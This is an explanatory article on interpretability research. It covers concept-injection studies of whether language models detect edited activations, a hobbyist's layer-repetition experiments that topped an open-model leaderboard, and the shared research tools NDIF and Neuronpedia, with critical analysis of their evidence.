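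Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, of the University of Texas at Austin, helped to separate the two steps. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. On Qwen, they also compared an injection that continued during the answer with one that stopped at the end of the prompt. Stopping the injection early hardly changed how often the model reported one, but at middle and late layers the model mentioned the right concept far less often. So Sridharan's second step seems right for those layers, but the model's "yes" doesn't depend on a vector that is active during the answer.

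### Something happened, but what?

Lederman and Mahowald argue that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects an anomaly without identifying it. The models they tested often guessed "apple", whatever the injected concept was. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, earlier than its right ones, which suggests that the model reports the anomaly first and identifies the concept later, if at all.

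They also found reasons to doubt the detection itself. In one control, the steered model read a conversation between a researcher and another model and had to judge whether the other model had received an injected thought. At many layers it said yes about as often as it did about itself, although it had no evidence either way. The steered Qwen also said yes in up to 16% of cases when asked, under the same set-up, whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, compared with 30% to 60% for the real question. Without steering, it never said yes to the Trump question.

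At early layers, the models answered yes more often about themselves than about the other model. Lederman and Mahowald first took this as a sign that the models had direct access to their own states. They lost confidence in that reading when long prompts about the model itself also lowered the rate, which showed that prompt length had produced much of the gap.

The list experiment seems to contradict Lederman and Mahowald, since choosing among nine concepts requires some information about content. They reply that it shows only that the effects of steering persist in the cache, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. A model might detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and separately retain a trace of "love" that makes it more likely to choose "love" from a list. Together, these two effects would produce every result in the paper.

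### Looking for the mechanism

A team led by Uzay Macar, with Lindsey among the co-authors, looked for the circuit responsible in Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open-weight models. Lindsey's involvement links the work to Anthropic. As Pearson-Vogel and colleagues summarise it, some features in later layers act as gates that produce a "no" by default. An injection activates what Macar's team calls evidence carriers, which are features in earlier layers that suppress the gates.

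The team also removed the direction in the activations that makes the model refuse requests. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. The base model, before chat training, did not show the ability. Vogel had guessed that chat training teaches models to deny introspection. On this evidence, chat training may do that and also create the ability.

A default "no" that evidence can switch off would explain why Qwen 32B's "yes" fades in the last layers and depends so much on wording. But nobody has checked whether Qwen contains the same circuit.

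Hobbyists have had more trouble identifying the mechanism. A newcomer who replied to *Introspection or confusion?* ran Godet's comparison on Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. When the injected concept was "sandwich", the answer to the question about injected thoughts changed to "yes" before the answer to the control question did. With "water", both answers changed together, as Godet would expect. The hobbyist looked for an internal difference between these two kinds of cases and found no consistent pattern. One attention head that attended to the injection when the model correctly said yes was also more active when the model wrongly said yes to the control question. Using published sparse autoencoders, the hobbyist found the injected concept at the injection layer and "yes" features in later layers, but nothing that connected them. The hobbyist needed more computing time before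 trying again.

Training can greatly improve detection. Rivera and Africa fine-tuned models for the task, and their best one detected 95.5% of injections of concepts that were not in its training data and named 71.2%, according to vgel and colleagues. Surprisingly, the fine-tuned models became easier to steer. But fine-tuning may create a mechanism specific to the test, so the result is weak evidence of what an ordinary model can do.

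### Prompts that imitate an injection

In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel of New York University raise an objection that better noise controls can't answer. In the usual design, every trial either has an injection or is normal, so "someone edited my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Accuracy therefore can't show which of the two the model is reporting.

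They therefore added a third kind of trial, which they call "gaslight", in which the prompt pushes the model towards a concept but the activations are unchanged. Four open-weight models frequently classified these trials as injections, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two apart. The typos exposed the same weakness in Godet's localization test.

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense has two requirements. One is privileged access, meaning that the model's report must depend on something an observer couldn't work out from the input. Concept injection meets this requirement by design, but some other tests don't. In one, a model learns from examples to predict labels that researchers derived from its activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier does as well as the model using only the input embeddings.

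The other requirement, which they call second-order computation, is close to Lindsey's fourth condition, that the report must come from a representation of the state itself. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector gets too long would detect injections reliably, but nobody would say it monitors itself. Accuracy alone can't distinguish such a program from a model that monitors itself.

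Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that a prompt also changes a model's activations, so a model that confuses the two kinds of trial might have access to its internal state but be wrong about what caused it. This is a fair point about access, but it implies that the model may not know that anyone intervened.

### What is still in dispute

The team now describes its finding as "concept-specific intervention reporting" and keeps the word introspection as shorthand. It claims that an injected concept persists in the cache and that, under some prompts, later layers use it to answer whether a concept was injected and which one. For Qwen 32B, the results with random vectors and the shuffled list are hard to explain as noise or a habit of saying yes. The result depends heavily on the prompt and the concept, and the evidence from the two larger models is weaker.

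Researchers don't yet know whether one mechanism does both jobs, or why the "yes" fades in the last layers. Every result that supports the strongest claim, that a model represents its own states as such, could also be explained by a simpler account.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have not run the gaslight test on Qwen 32B. To do so, they would need to use a prompt that suggests a concept as strongly as the vector does and, in the injected trials, remove the vector before the question.

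## Repeating a model's middle layers on two gaming GPUs

In 2024 David Noel Ng took a 72-billion-parameter model, ran seven of its 80 layers twice, and reached first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. He changed no weights and added no vector to the activations. He used two RTX 4090 gaming cards in his basement to search for the right layers.

Ng (2026) published the full account, *LLM Neuroanatomy*, in March 2026, almost two years later. He had once researched brains at a neurobiology institute and wanted to write a proper paper, but as a hobbyist with no affiliation he gave up and started a blog. He used his own hardware, though he also thanks the appliedAI Institute for an unspecified amount of time on H100 cards that helped scale the experiments.

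### Where the idea came from

Ng had noticed in late 2023 that some models could read and answer questions in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. He guessed that early layers translate the input into an internal form, middle layers reason in it, and late layers translate the result back.

A second clue was Goliath-120b, a model made by a hobbyist called Alpindale, who interleaved overlapping blocks of layers from two fine-tunes of Llama 2 70B. At the first join, the output of one model's first 16 layers went into layer 8 of the other. In training, no layer had received the output of a later layer, yet Goliath wrote coherent text. Ng concluded that a model might still work if its middle layers were repeated.

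Repeating layers wasn't new. *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (2020) describes copying layers of BERT, an older language model, and then fine-tuning the enlarged model, a step Ng left out.

### How a layer range works

Two numbers, i and j, define each variant. The model runs layers 0 to j − 1, jumps back to layer i, and continues to the end, so layers i to j − 1 run twice. For a model with nine layers and the pair (2, 7), the order is:

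0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8

A model with N layers has N(N + 1)/2 such pairs. For the 80 layers of Qwen2-72B that makes 3,240, plus the unmodified model.

The weights of a 72-billion-parameter model take up 36 GB at 4 bits each, and the two cards have 48 GB between them. Ng ran quantised models with ExLlamaV2, a program for running language models on consumer GPUs. Repeated layers need no extra memory for weights, because the software reuses the originals. They do need their own keys and values in the KV cache, and they take extra time to run. Ng couldn't fine-tune a model this size on the cards, even with LoRA, because 48 GB wasn't enough memory.

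### Thirty-two questions

Running the leaderboard's six benchmarks on every variant would have taken years, so Ng used two quick tests of 16 questions each. In one, the model had to give the result of a hard calculation, such as the cube root of a 14-digit number, without writing out any working. In the other, taken from EQ-Bench, the model read about a social situation and estimated how strongly a character would feel certain emotions. Ng chose very different tasks, hoping that a variant that did better on both had improved in some general way.

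The models often got a calculation nearly right and left off the last digit, so Ng gave partial credit:

score = (1 − |a − e| / max(a, e)) × (1 − p/m)

Here a is the correct answer and e is the model's, with zeros added to the shorter one to make them equally long. Before that, their lengths differed by p digits, and the longer one had m digits. If the answer is 4302459 and the model writes 430245, the first factor is almost 1 and the second is 6/7, so the score is 0.86.

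But a model that writes 5000000 also scores 0.86. The test therefore gives a rough estimate of the right length about the same score as an answer with six of seven digits correct, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better arithmetic.

Each variant took a few minutes. At three minutes each, the whole sweep would take just under a week. The best pair was (45, 52), which runs layers 45 to 51 twice and needs about 9% more computation per token.

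### The scores, benchmark by benchmark

Ng ran his search on Qwen2-72B but applied the result to *calme-2.1-qwen2-72b*, a fine-tune by the user MaziyarPanahi. He named the new model RYS-XLarge, for "repeat your self", and submitted it to the leaderboard. The "before" column below is calculated from the new scores and percentage changes in his post.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After | Change in points |
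|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following exact instructions | 81.63 | 79.96 | −1.67 |
| BBH | varied reasoning puzzles | 57.33 | 58.77 | +1.44 |
| MATH Level 5 | competition mathematics | 36.03 | 38.97 | +2.94 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 17.45 | 17.90 | +0.45 |
| MuSR | reasoning over long stories | 20.15 | 23.72 | +3.57 |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge in many subjects | 49.05 | 49.20 | +0.15 |
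| Average | | 43.61 | 44.75 | +1.14 |

The post's most striking figure, a 17.72% gain on MuSR, is relative and amounts to 3.6 points. MuSR and MATH together account for nearly all of the net gain. Ng, posting as dnhkng in the Hacker News forum thread *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, claimed an improvement on all the benchmarks, but the IFEval score fell.

Ng's scores on his own two tests are weak evidence, because the best of 3,240 variants on 32 questions will score well above average by luck alone. The highest of that many independent random scores lies about 3.5 standard deviations above the average, though the true figure is lower here because neighbouring variants share most of their layers. Ng's leaderboard scores are much better evidence, because he hadn't used any of the leaderboard's benchmarks to choose the layers.

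The evidence is still a single comparison without margins of error. Most of the first-place score came from the fine-tune, which already averaged 43.6 before Ng repeated its middle layers.

### What a closed leaderboard can prove

Ng adds that, as of early 2026, the top four models on the leaderboard all descended from RYS-XLarge. The leaderboard had closed by then, though he doesn't say when, so the ranking can't show how these descendants compare with models released after it closed.

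It also doesn't show that the repeated layers put the four models on top. One of them, *calme-2.4-rys-78b*, is MaziyarPanahi's fine-tune of RYS-XLarge. It averages 50.77, which is 6 points above RYS-XLarge and about five times what Ng gained by repeating layers. To find out whether the repeated layers helped, someone would have to give the ordinary 80-layer model the same fine-tuning and see whether it scored lower.

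Ng suspects that fine-tuning repaired the join where the output of layer 51 enters layer 45. He may be right, but extra training on suitable data would also raise the scores. He writes that some leaderboard entrants were clearly training on the test questions. He doesn't accuse any of the four of this, but the practice makes a fine-tuned model's score there hard to trust.

### Is the block a circuit?

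According to Ng, the seven layers form a circuit, a sequence of steps that only works as a whole. He says repeating one layer is useless, but repeating all seven gives the model a chance to correct its first attempt.

His main evidence is that repeating a single layer of Qwen2-72B almost always made it worse. He also found sharp boundaries in a newer model, GLM-4.7. When the repeated block started at layer 35, the model's maths score rose only if the block ended at around layer 43 to 46. Shorter and longer blocks either had no effect or lowered the score.

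These results show that the location of the repeated layers matters, but not that each layer performs a distinct step. Some of the evidence against that idea comes from Ng himself.

In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, also from March 2026, he repeated the search on Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers. By then he owned a desktop, built for about €9,000, with two of Nvidia's GH200 data-centre chips. Besides testing single blocks, he repeated each layer up to eight times and tested 3,024 combinations of blocks. He also trained a small statistical model on 4,411 measured results, checked it on another 232, and used it to rank two million more variants.

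Ng knew that 16 questions per test were too few for final claims, so he retested 397 of the best variants on 120 calculations and 139 social scenarios. The largest combined gain in the two scores, each of which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.240 on the small tests and 0.129 on the larger ones. The question sets differ in difficulty, but some of the drop is to be expected after choosing the best variants on so few questions.

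Only four variants had no rival that was both smaller and better:

| Layers repeated | Extra layers | Maths | Emotions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | +0.0179 | +0.0945 | +0.1124 |
| 31–33 | 3 | +0.0207 | +0.0972 | +0.1179 |
| 30–34 | 5 | +0.0279 | +0.0979 | +0.1257 |
| 26–33 | 8 | +0.0279 | +0.1009 | +0.1288 |

Repeating layer 33 alone gives 87% of the gain from repeating eight layers. Ng takes this as evidence of a small core circuit around layers 30 to 34, but his reasoning implies that repeating a single layer should have done almost nothing. He jokes in the post that counting layer 33 as a block "makes the story nicer".

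In Ng's sweep of single layers, which used the small tests, no repeat raised the emotion score by more than 0.013. On the larger test, repeating layer 33 raised it by 0.0945. Ng doesn't comment on the difference, but it suggests that a test with only 16 scenarios can miss a real effect as easily as it can show a false one.

In the second post, unlike in the first, Ng searched and validated on the same two kinds of question, so the results don't show whether Qwen3.5 got better at anything else.

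### Do the middle layers share a language?

Ng offers separate evidence for his three-part picture of early, middle and late layers. He ran a scientific sentence and a line of poetry through Qwen3.5-27B, each in English and Chinese, and compared the activations at every layer by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The average similarity across layers was 0.920 between a sentence and its translation and 0.882 between different sentences in the same language. Most of this difference came from the middle of the model, where the repeatable layers also are.

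Ng then subtracted the average of the four vectors at each layer, which makes them add up to zero. If each sentence lies close to its translation, the two pairs must then point away from each other, whatever the model is doing. Ng found that different sentences in the same language pointed in opposite directions and took this as a sign that the model actively separates meaning from language. The raw similarities do support his picture, but four sentences are a very small sample and provide no evidence about circuits.

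### Other people try it

Ng released his code and test questions, and hobbyists soon used them. Austin's Nerdy Things' *One Layer, +12%* describes a full sweep of Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, which tested 667 variants in about nine hours on a single RTX 3090. The unmodified model had a combined score of 1.054 on the 32 questions. Repeating layer 21 raised this by 11.9%, to 1.179, and required 2.8% more computation. The best variant repeated 22 layers and scored only 1.202.

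Fourteen of the 35 single-layer repeats beat the unmodified model. The blogger calls this a surprise, although random changes with no average effect would do about as well. The size of the gain at layer 21 is more interesting, but it was the best result in a large search on 32 questions, and the post reports no second test.

Austin's Nerdy Things explains the result by contrast with Ng's 27-billion-parameter model, where repeating a single layer supposedly does little because the layers are more specialised. It lists the gain from repeating layer 33 as 1.5%, but in Ng's table that number is the increase in model size. Repeating that layer gave most of the largest gain Ng found with any variant, so the contrast largely disappears.

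The best variant also fits poorly with the three-part picture. It repeats layers 14 to 35, which feeds the last layer's output back into the middle, although the same post reports that repeating late layers produces garbage.

A reader called hashmap posted another attempt in the Hacker News thread, using a model with 80 layers and an informal set of questions. Ng's seven-layer repeat moved the overall score from 0.539 to 0.545, improving maths but worsening reasoning and word problems. Running layers 48 to 53 two extra times instead raised the score to 0.774. hashmap found that running those layers in reverse order made little difference, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they carry out steps in a fixed order, like a recipe. Ng replied that he was glad to see a replication, but his own choice of layers had almost no effect on the overall score in this test.

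Panuganti (2026), in *CircuitProbe*, tried to make the search cheaper. Panuganti, an independent researcher, predicts which blocks to repeat from activation statistics, in under five minutes on an ordinary processor. The method picks blocks near the start and the end of the model, where Ng had found that repetition does harm. On a test of 250 questions, the results were:

| Model | Before | After | Difference in questions |
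|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 40.0% | 42.4% | +6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 60.4% | +1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.2% | 54.0% | +12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.4% | 48.8% | −4 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 16.4% | 26.4% | +25 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.8% | 47.2% | −14 |

Panuganti concludes that repetition consistently helps small models and harms larger ones. One question out of 250 is too little evidence for "consistently". The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen also unexpectedly beats the two larger ones, so the scoring may be unreliable.

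Searching for the best variant on a tiny test can produce a gain that doesn't hold on a larger one, as happened with Mistral. The best of 12 variants raised its score on a reasoning probe from 29.4% to 70.6%, but its score fell on the 250-question test. The probe percentages fit a set of 17 questions, with 5 right before and 12 after.

### A gain in the first layers

*Layer Duplication in LLMs* (Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar, 2025), the only peer-reviewed study here that repeats layers without further training, reached a different conclusion about which layers to repeat. It tested four Pythia models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on ten tasks from BigBench, a large collection of language tests, and duplicated only the attention part of one layer at a time. The study appeared in the Findings volume of EMNLP, a major conference on language processing.

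Duplicating one of the layers in the first tenth of the model raised scores by 8.8% on average. Duplicating middle layers gave mixed results, and duplicating late ones mostly lowered scores. Adding more copies soon stopped helping. On a task about spotting the odd word out, the 160-million-parameter model gained 7% when its first layer was duplicated once, 18% when it was duplicated twice and 22% at four times.

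These gains are also relative, so a rise of 8.8% from a score of 25% is about two points. Small models do badly on many of these tasks, which makes relative changes look large, and one task has only 39 questions. The first tenth of a small Pythia is also only one to three layers.

Eyal and colleagues briefly tested larger models, where duplicating the first layer's attention gave average gains of 8.4% for Pythia 6.9B and 6.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, so the pattern isn't limited to tiny models. It doesn't directly contradict Ng's results, because he repeated whole layers, including the part that processes each token separately, in a model about 70 times as large as the biggest Pythia in the main experiment. Running both methods on one mid-sized model with the same questions would show whether model size or the choice of which part to repeat explains the difference.

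Other work supports Ng's finding about the middle layers. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) divides a model into six blocks of four layers and finds that the third and fourth blocks are usually the best to repeat, though the model in that experiment was trained further with the repetition in place. Without such training, repetition can fail wherever it is applied in the model. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) tests every start and end point for the loop in Gemma 2 2B, with a loop count of three. All the variants did worse than the original on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

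### An explanation without circuits

Middle layers may tolerate repetition because each one changes the residual stream so little. The developers of Mi:dm 2.0, a Korean-English model, enlarged an 8-billion-parameter model by duplicating layers 7 to 29. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that they chose those layers because the vectors going into and coming out of them were almost parallel. *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* found that some of what layers do is also dispensable, since removing half the attention layers of Llama 3 70B reduced its performance by only 1.8%.

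This explains why repetition does no harm. It could also explain a gain. Let F(h) be everything a block adds to the vector h. After two passes, the result is:

h + F(h) + F(h + F(h))

If the block's correction F(h) is small compared with its input h, the second pass receives nearly the same input as the first and adds nearly the same correction, so the total is roughly h + 2F(h). Repeating the block would then roughly double its effect, much like increasing the strength of a steering vector. This might help some tasks and hurt others, such as following exact instructions.

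Ng could test this on his own machine by running the block once, doubling its correction, and comparing the scores with those from a real second pass. If the scores matched, the improvement would not come from refining the first attempt and would require no extra computation. Ng doesn't report this experiment in either of his first two posts.

### What it cost to work alone

Ng's search took days on two cards. At three minutes per variant, it would have used about 320 GPU-hours, which would cost about $650 at the $2 hourly rate used for data-centre cards, a small sum for a leaderboard result. But after the leaderboard closed, he stopped for lack of powerful GPUs and resumed only once he had built the larger machine. He half-jokingly asked Nvidia for a machine in his first post and the big AI laboratories for Nvidia hardware in his second. He guessed on Hacker News that he had reached his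 household's spending limit.

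## Shared tools that replace a private GPU

Two free services let people who can't afford a machine like Ng's read and edit the activations of open-weight models over the internet, using other people's hardware. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded project at Northeastern University in Boston, runs a researcher's own code inside large models. Neuronpedia, a website created by the engineer Johnny Lin, offers ready-made tools in a browser.

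### Which models researchers study

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured how far interpretability research lags behind the best open models. They took 184 papers from a 2024 survey of the field and looked up the MMLU score of the largest open-weight model in each. In 60.6% of the papers since February 2023, that model scored under 40% on this multiple-choice test, where guessing gets about 25%. Few papers studied models that scored 70% or more, although stronger open models were available by then.

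The team attributes part of this gap to engineering, because a researcher using a model with more than about 70 billion parameters has to split it across many GPUs and fit the experiment into the software that coordinates them. But the survey can't show how much of the gap is due to choice. Someone who wants to trace every step of a computation may prefer GPT-2 because it is small.

### From four lines of Python to a remote model

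NDIF's users write experiments with NNsight, a free Python library from the same team. It does the job of the hooks described earlier, but the model can be on another computer. One of the paper's examples comes down to four lines:

```python
with lm.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    neurons = lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj.input
    neurons[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    token = lm.output["logits"][:, -1].argmax().save()
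```

Here `lm` is Llama 3.1 8B. The part of a layer that processes each token separately computes a long list of numbers, called neurons, and then projects them back to the length of the residual stream. The second line selects the neurons in layer 16, the third sets three of them to 10 at the last token, and the fourth keeps the most probable next token. With this edit, the model produces "lie" instead of "truth".

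In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, this happens in six steps:

1. NNsight loads an outline of the model on the user's computer, with the names and shapes of the layers but no weights, so the user needs no GPU.
2. It records the operations in the block as a graph without running them. The model's own computation is also a graph, and the library notes where the two connect. A "getter" carries a value from the model to the user's code, such as the final logits. A "setter" carries a value back, such as the 10 that goes into the three neurons.
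3. It converts the user's graph to JSON, a common text format, and sends it to NDIF with the prompt.
4. NDIF forwards the request to a copy of the model that is already in GPU memory. If the model is spread over several GPUs, each of them receives the whole graph.
5. The model processes the prompt, and the user's operations run at the points where the graphs connect.
6. NDIF sends back only what the user marked with `save`, which in this example is the number of one token.

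If the user had saved the whole output, NDIF would have returned a logit for each of Llama's 128,256 vocabulary tokens at every position, or about 640,000 numbers for this short prompt.

The combined graph can't contain a loop. Layer 20 depends on layer 10, so a user can't use layer 20's output to set layer 10's in the same pass. That takes two passes, but NNsight can bundle several passes into one request so the user waits in the queue only once.

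Vogel's introspection test would also fit this format. A researcher could process the whole conversation in a single pass and add the vector only at the tokens of the first part, instead of removing it partway through. The answer would be the same, because earlier tokens never depend on later ones. Anyone with access to NDIF could try the test on Llama 3.1 70B without renting a GPU.

### Sharing one copy of a model

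Many people can use the same copy of a model because each edit applies to a single run and doesn't change the weights. Anthropic has an internal system called Garçon for the same kind of work. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, Garçon lets researchers run any code they like, which makes sharing a model unsafe, so each researcher needs a separate copy.

Newer versions of NNsight have moved closer to that approach. According to NNsight's guide for AI coding agents, the library now extracts the code in the block, compiles it and runs it in a separate thread, which pauses whenever it needs a value the model hasn't computed yet. Users can now print values or write ordinary "if" statements, but they must request layers in the order the model runs them. Requesting layer 5 before layer 2 causes an error. The paper's safety argument relied partly on the graph, so NDIF presumably now needs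 other ways to limit what a user's code can do.

Keeping models loaded saves time. On a private cluster, a researcher first has to wait for the weights to load, which takes longer for larger models. The team compared the two setups by timing activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, on Meta's OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Sending the experiment to NDIF added a roughly constant delay, but NDIF was faster for models of about 3 billion parameters or more. These timings used one batch of 32 examples, so they don't measure how long people wait when the service is busy.

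An older project, Petals, spreads a model's layers over volunteers' computers. To edit activations, Petals users must download them, change them and send them back. In the team's test, Petals and NDIF were about equally fast when the model only processed text, but NDIF was much faster when the experiment involved edits, because it makes them on the machines running the model.

### What NDIF offers, and to whom

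The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* puts the grant at $9 million. David Bau, who heads the Bau Lab, directs NDIF, which runs on Delta, a computing cluster at the University of Illinois.

In mid-2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed one machine with eight H200 cards and six machines with four A40 cards each, 32 GPUs in all. Running all of them for a year would come to about 280,000 GPU-hours, which is less than the estimate given earlier for training Pythia. NDIF featured four models:

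| Model | Memory for the weights | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 GB | hot |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 140 GB | hot |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | warm |
| DeepSeek R1 (671B) | 671 GB at 8 bits | warm |

"Hot" models are presumably always loaded, while NDIF loads "warm" ones on request. The H200 machine has about 1,130 GB of memory, so it can't hold the two largest models at once. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also shows OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, an image generator and EleutherAI's GPT-J, and says users can deploy other models, including checkpoints, on demand.

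Access to NDIF is free but restricted. NDIF's *The Fabric* says the publicly funded hardware is for educational and research users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. NDIF's *Get Started* describes all the models as "open for public use", but *Remote Execution*, from the documentation for the interpretability tool lmprobe, warns that only users based in the United States have access. An independent researcher elsewhere will probably need an American collaborator, and it is unclear whether an American hobbyist with no institution qualifies. Anyone can run NNsight on their own hardware. NDIF also has a web application, Workbench, for people who don't write code.

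The service doesn't help with closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer the same kind of access to their own models without giving away the weights, and encourage them to do so. NDIF is also a poor fit for very large searches. Testing each of Ng's 3,240 variants on 32 questions would take more than 100,000 prompts on a 72-billion-parameter model that other people are waiting to use.

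NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that used the service or the NNsight library. That figure includes work people ran on their own machines, so it doesn't measure how many researchers needed the remote models. NNsight 0.8.4, released in November 2026, still comes with instructions for running code on NDIF.

### How Neuronpedia began

Lin, who had worked at Apple and founded a privacy start-up, launched Neuronpedia in 2023 as a game in which visitors wrote explanations of what individual neurons respond to. As researchers turned from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders, the site's focus changed too. *Announcing Neuronpedia* explains that the site would now host models and autoencoders and show the data for each feature. Lin worked on it full time, and the researcher Joseph Bloom helped direct it.

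Lin paid some of the early bills himself. *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, a page on the charitable funding website Manifund, thanks Manifund's staff as the project's first donors. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for reducing risks from AI and other technologies, then paid for a year of work. By October 2026, Neuronpedia also listed Open Philanthropy, AISTOF and Anthropic as supporters. Decode Research, the small organisation that runs the site, once asked for money for the computing behind its feature pages. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied on Manifund that he expected to fund at least part of it.

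Neuronpedia released its code as open source in March 2025, along with 4 terabytes of data (Lin, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, 2025). If the site lost its funding, someone else could start a copy, but they would have to pay for the GPUs that run its live features.

### Features, steering and circuit graphs

Neuronpedia has a page for each feature, showing the texts on which the feature is most active, how often it is active, and which next tokens it makes more likely. Visitors can type in their own text to see whether the feature activates. They can also search more than 50 million features and other vectors by the wording of their descriptions, or by running a text through the model to see which ones it activates. Language models write many of the descriptions, and Jørgensen and Hansen's relabelling experiment showed how much a wrong description can distort a result.

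Steering works much as it did in Louapre's Eiffel Tower experiment. A visitor chooses a feature or supplies a vector, sets the strength, and chats with the altered model. They can also fix the random seed, which makes it easier for someone else to check a surprising answer. Neuronpedia also offers all of this through an API, so a researcher can test a hundred strengths with a script.

Circuit graphs show how features affect one another on a particular prompt. They rely on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but have a different task. An autoencoder reconstructs the vector it receives, whereas a transcoder takes the input to the part of a layer that processes each token separately and predicts its output. Because it does this through a small number of active features, a researcher can calculate how much one feature contributes to a later one. In the simplest case, for two features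 on the same token, the contribution is:

contribution = f × (d · e)

Here f is how active the first feature is, d is the direction it adds to the residual stream, and e is the direction the second feature responds to. If f is 4 for a "Dallas" feature and d · e is 0.5, the "Dallas" feature contributes 2 to a "Texas" feature. The software repeats this calculation for the important features on every token and draws the larger contributions as arrows.

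Anthropic developed the method on its own models. In the best-known example, a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph showed features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". Neuronpedia has a Dallas graph for Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google.

A graph like this is a hypothesis about the model, because the transcoders only approximate the layers they replace. The calculation also holds the attention patterns fixed, so the graph doesn't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. A researcher can test an arrow by suppressing the "Texas" feature and checking whether "Austin" becomes less likely.

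### SAELens and the first GPT-2 autoencoders

Someone has to train an autoencoder before Neuronpedia can show its features. Bloom trained and published one for the residual stream at each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. GPT-2 Small was also the first model whose autoencoder features the site offered. The training code grew into SAELens, a volunteer-maintained library for training autoencoders and loading published ones, so researchers don't have to write new loading code for every collection. *Decode*, a donation page for the organisation behind Neuronpedia, lists SAELens as one of the organisation's projects.

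GPT-2 Small was a practical choice because its residual stream has only 768 numbers per token. An autoencoder with 25,000 features therefore has about 38 million weights, and twelve of them have about 460 million, fewer than the second-smallest Gemma 3 model.

Training an autoencoder on one layer of a larger model is also affordable. Suppose the autoencoder has 65,536 features, the model has 8 billion parameters, and the training text is 500 million tokens. Running the text through the model would take about six hours on one H100, if the model processes text at three times the training speed given earlier for Olmo 3 7B. Training the autoencoder might add an hour or two. At $2 per GPU-hour, the job would cost less than $20, though most people would need several attempts to find good settings.

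### What a full collection costs

Building a circuit graph requires transcoders for every layer, and comparing layers requires autoencoders for all of them. Training these full sets is a much bigger job, and the largest collections come from Google DeepMind, which released Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, in July 2024. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that making it took about 15% of the computing needed to train Gemma 2 9B and 20 pebibytes of stored activations, and that the autoencoders have hundreds of billions of parameters in total.

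Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens. At the Olmo 3 speed, adjusted for the model's size, 15% of that training would take roughly 55,000 GPU-hours, or $110,000. (Google uses its own chips, so this is only a rough equivalent.) Storage may be the bigger obstacle. Twenty pebibytes would fill more than 1,100 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing the data for one month would cost about $450,000. Someone short of storage could recompute the activations each time, but would have to pay for more GPU time.

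Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, is larger still. Google DeepMind (2025) says it covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and puts the stored data at about 110 petabytes. The tools have more than a trillion parameters in total, over 20 times as many as the five Gemma 3 sizes combined.

The collection includes cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to every later layer as well as their own. In a model with 62 layers, that would require 1,953 sets of output weights instead of 62. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google had to design specialised code to keep the computing requirements from growing faster than the number of layers. Even an individual with enough GPU time would have to write similar code first.

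### How much depends on the laboratories

Google said it wanted the first Gemma Scope to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". A collection like that attracts outsiders to the models it covers, because they would have to train their own tools to study another model. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the circuit-tracing software as Anthropic Fellows, in a programme through which Anthropic supports outside researchers. The software lets people apply Anthropic's method to open-weight models, but they can't use it to check the graphs Anthropic published for Claude.

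In October 2026 Neuronpedia listed 35 releases and featured nine of them. Seven of the nine came from Anthropic, its fellows or Google DeepMind. These seven include three recent Anthropic projects: the Jacobian Lens, a viewer for attention heads, and a tool that translates activations into text.

Individuals produced a larger share of the rest. David Chanin is credited with five releases, including autoencoders for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3 7B. The Olmo release and several others have singular titles, which suggests that they cover one or a few layers rather than the whole model, as one would expect from the costs above.

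By October 2026, Neuronpedia covered the newer models Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, while NDIF's featured models dated from 2024 and early 2025. But what visitors can do with each model on Neuronpedia depends on which tools someone has trained for it. NDIF needs no pretrained features, and its users can write experiments that Neuronpedia's interface doesn't support. In August 2026, Neuronpedia announced interp-engine, software meant to make interpretability experiments faster and more standardised.

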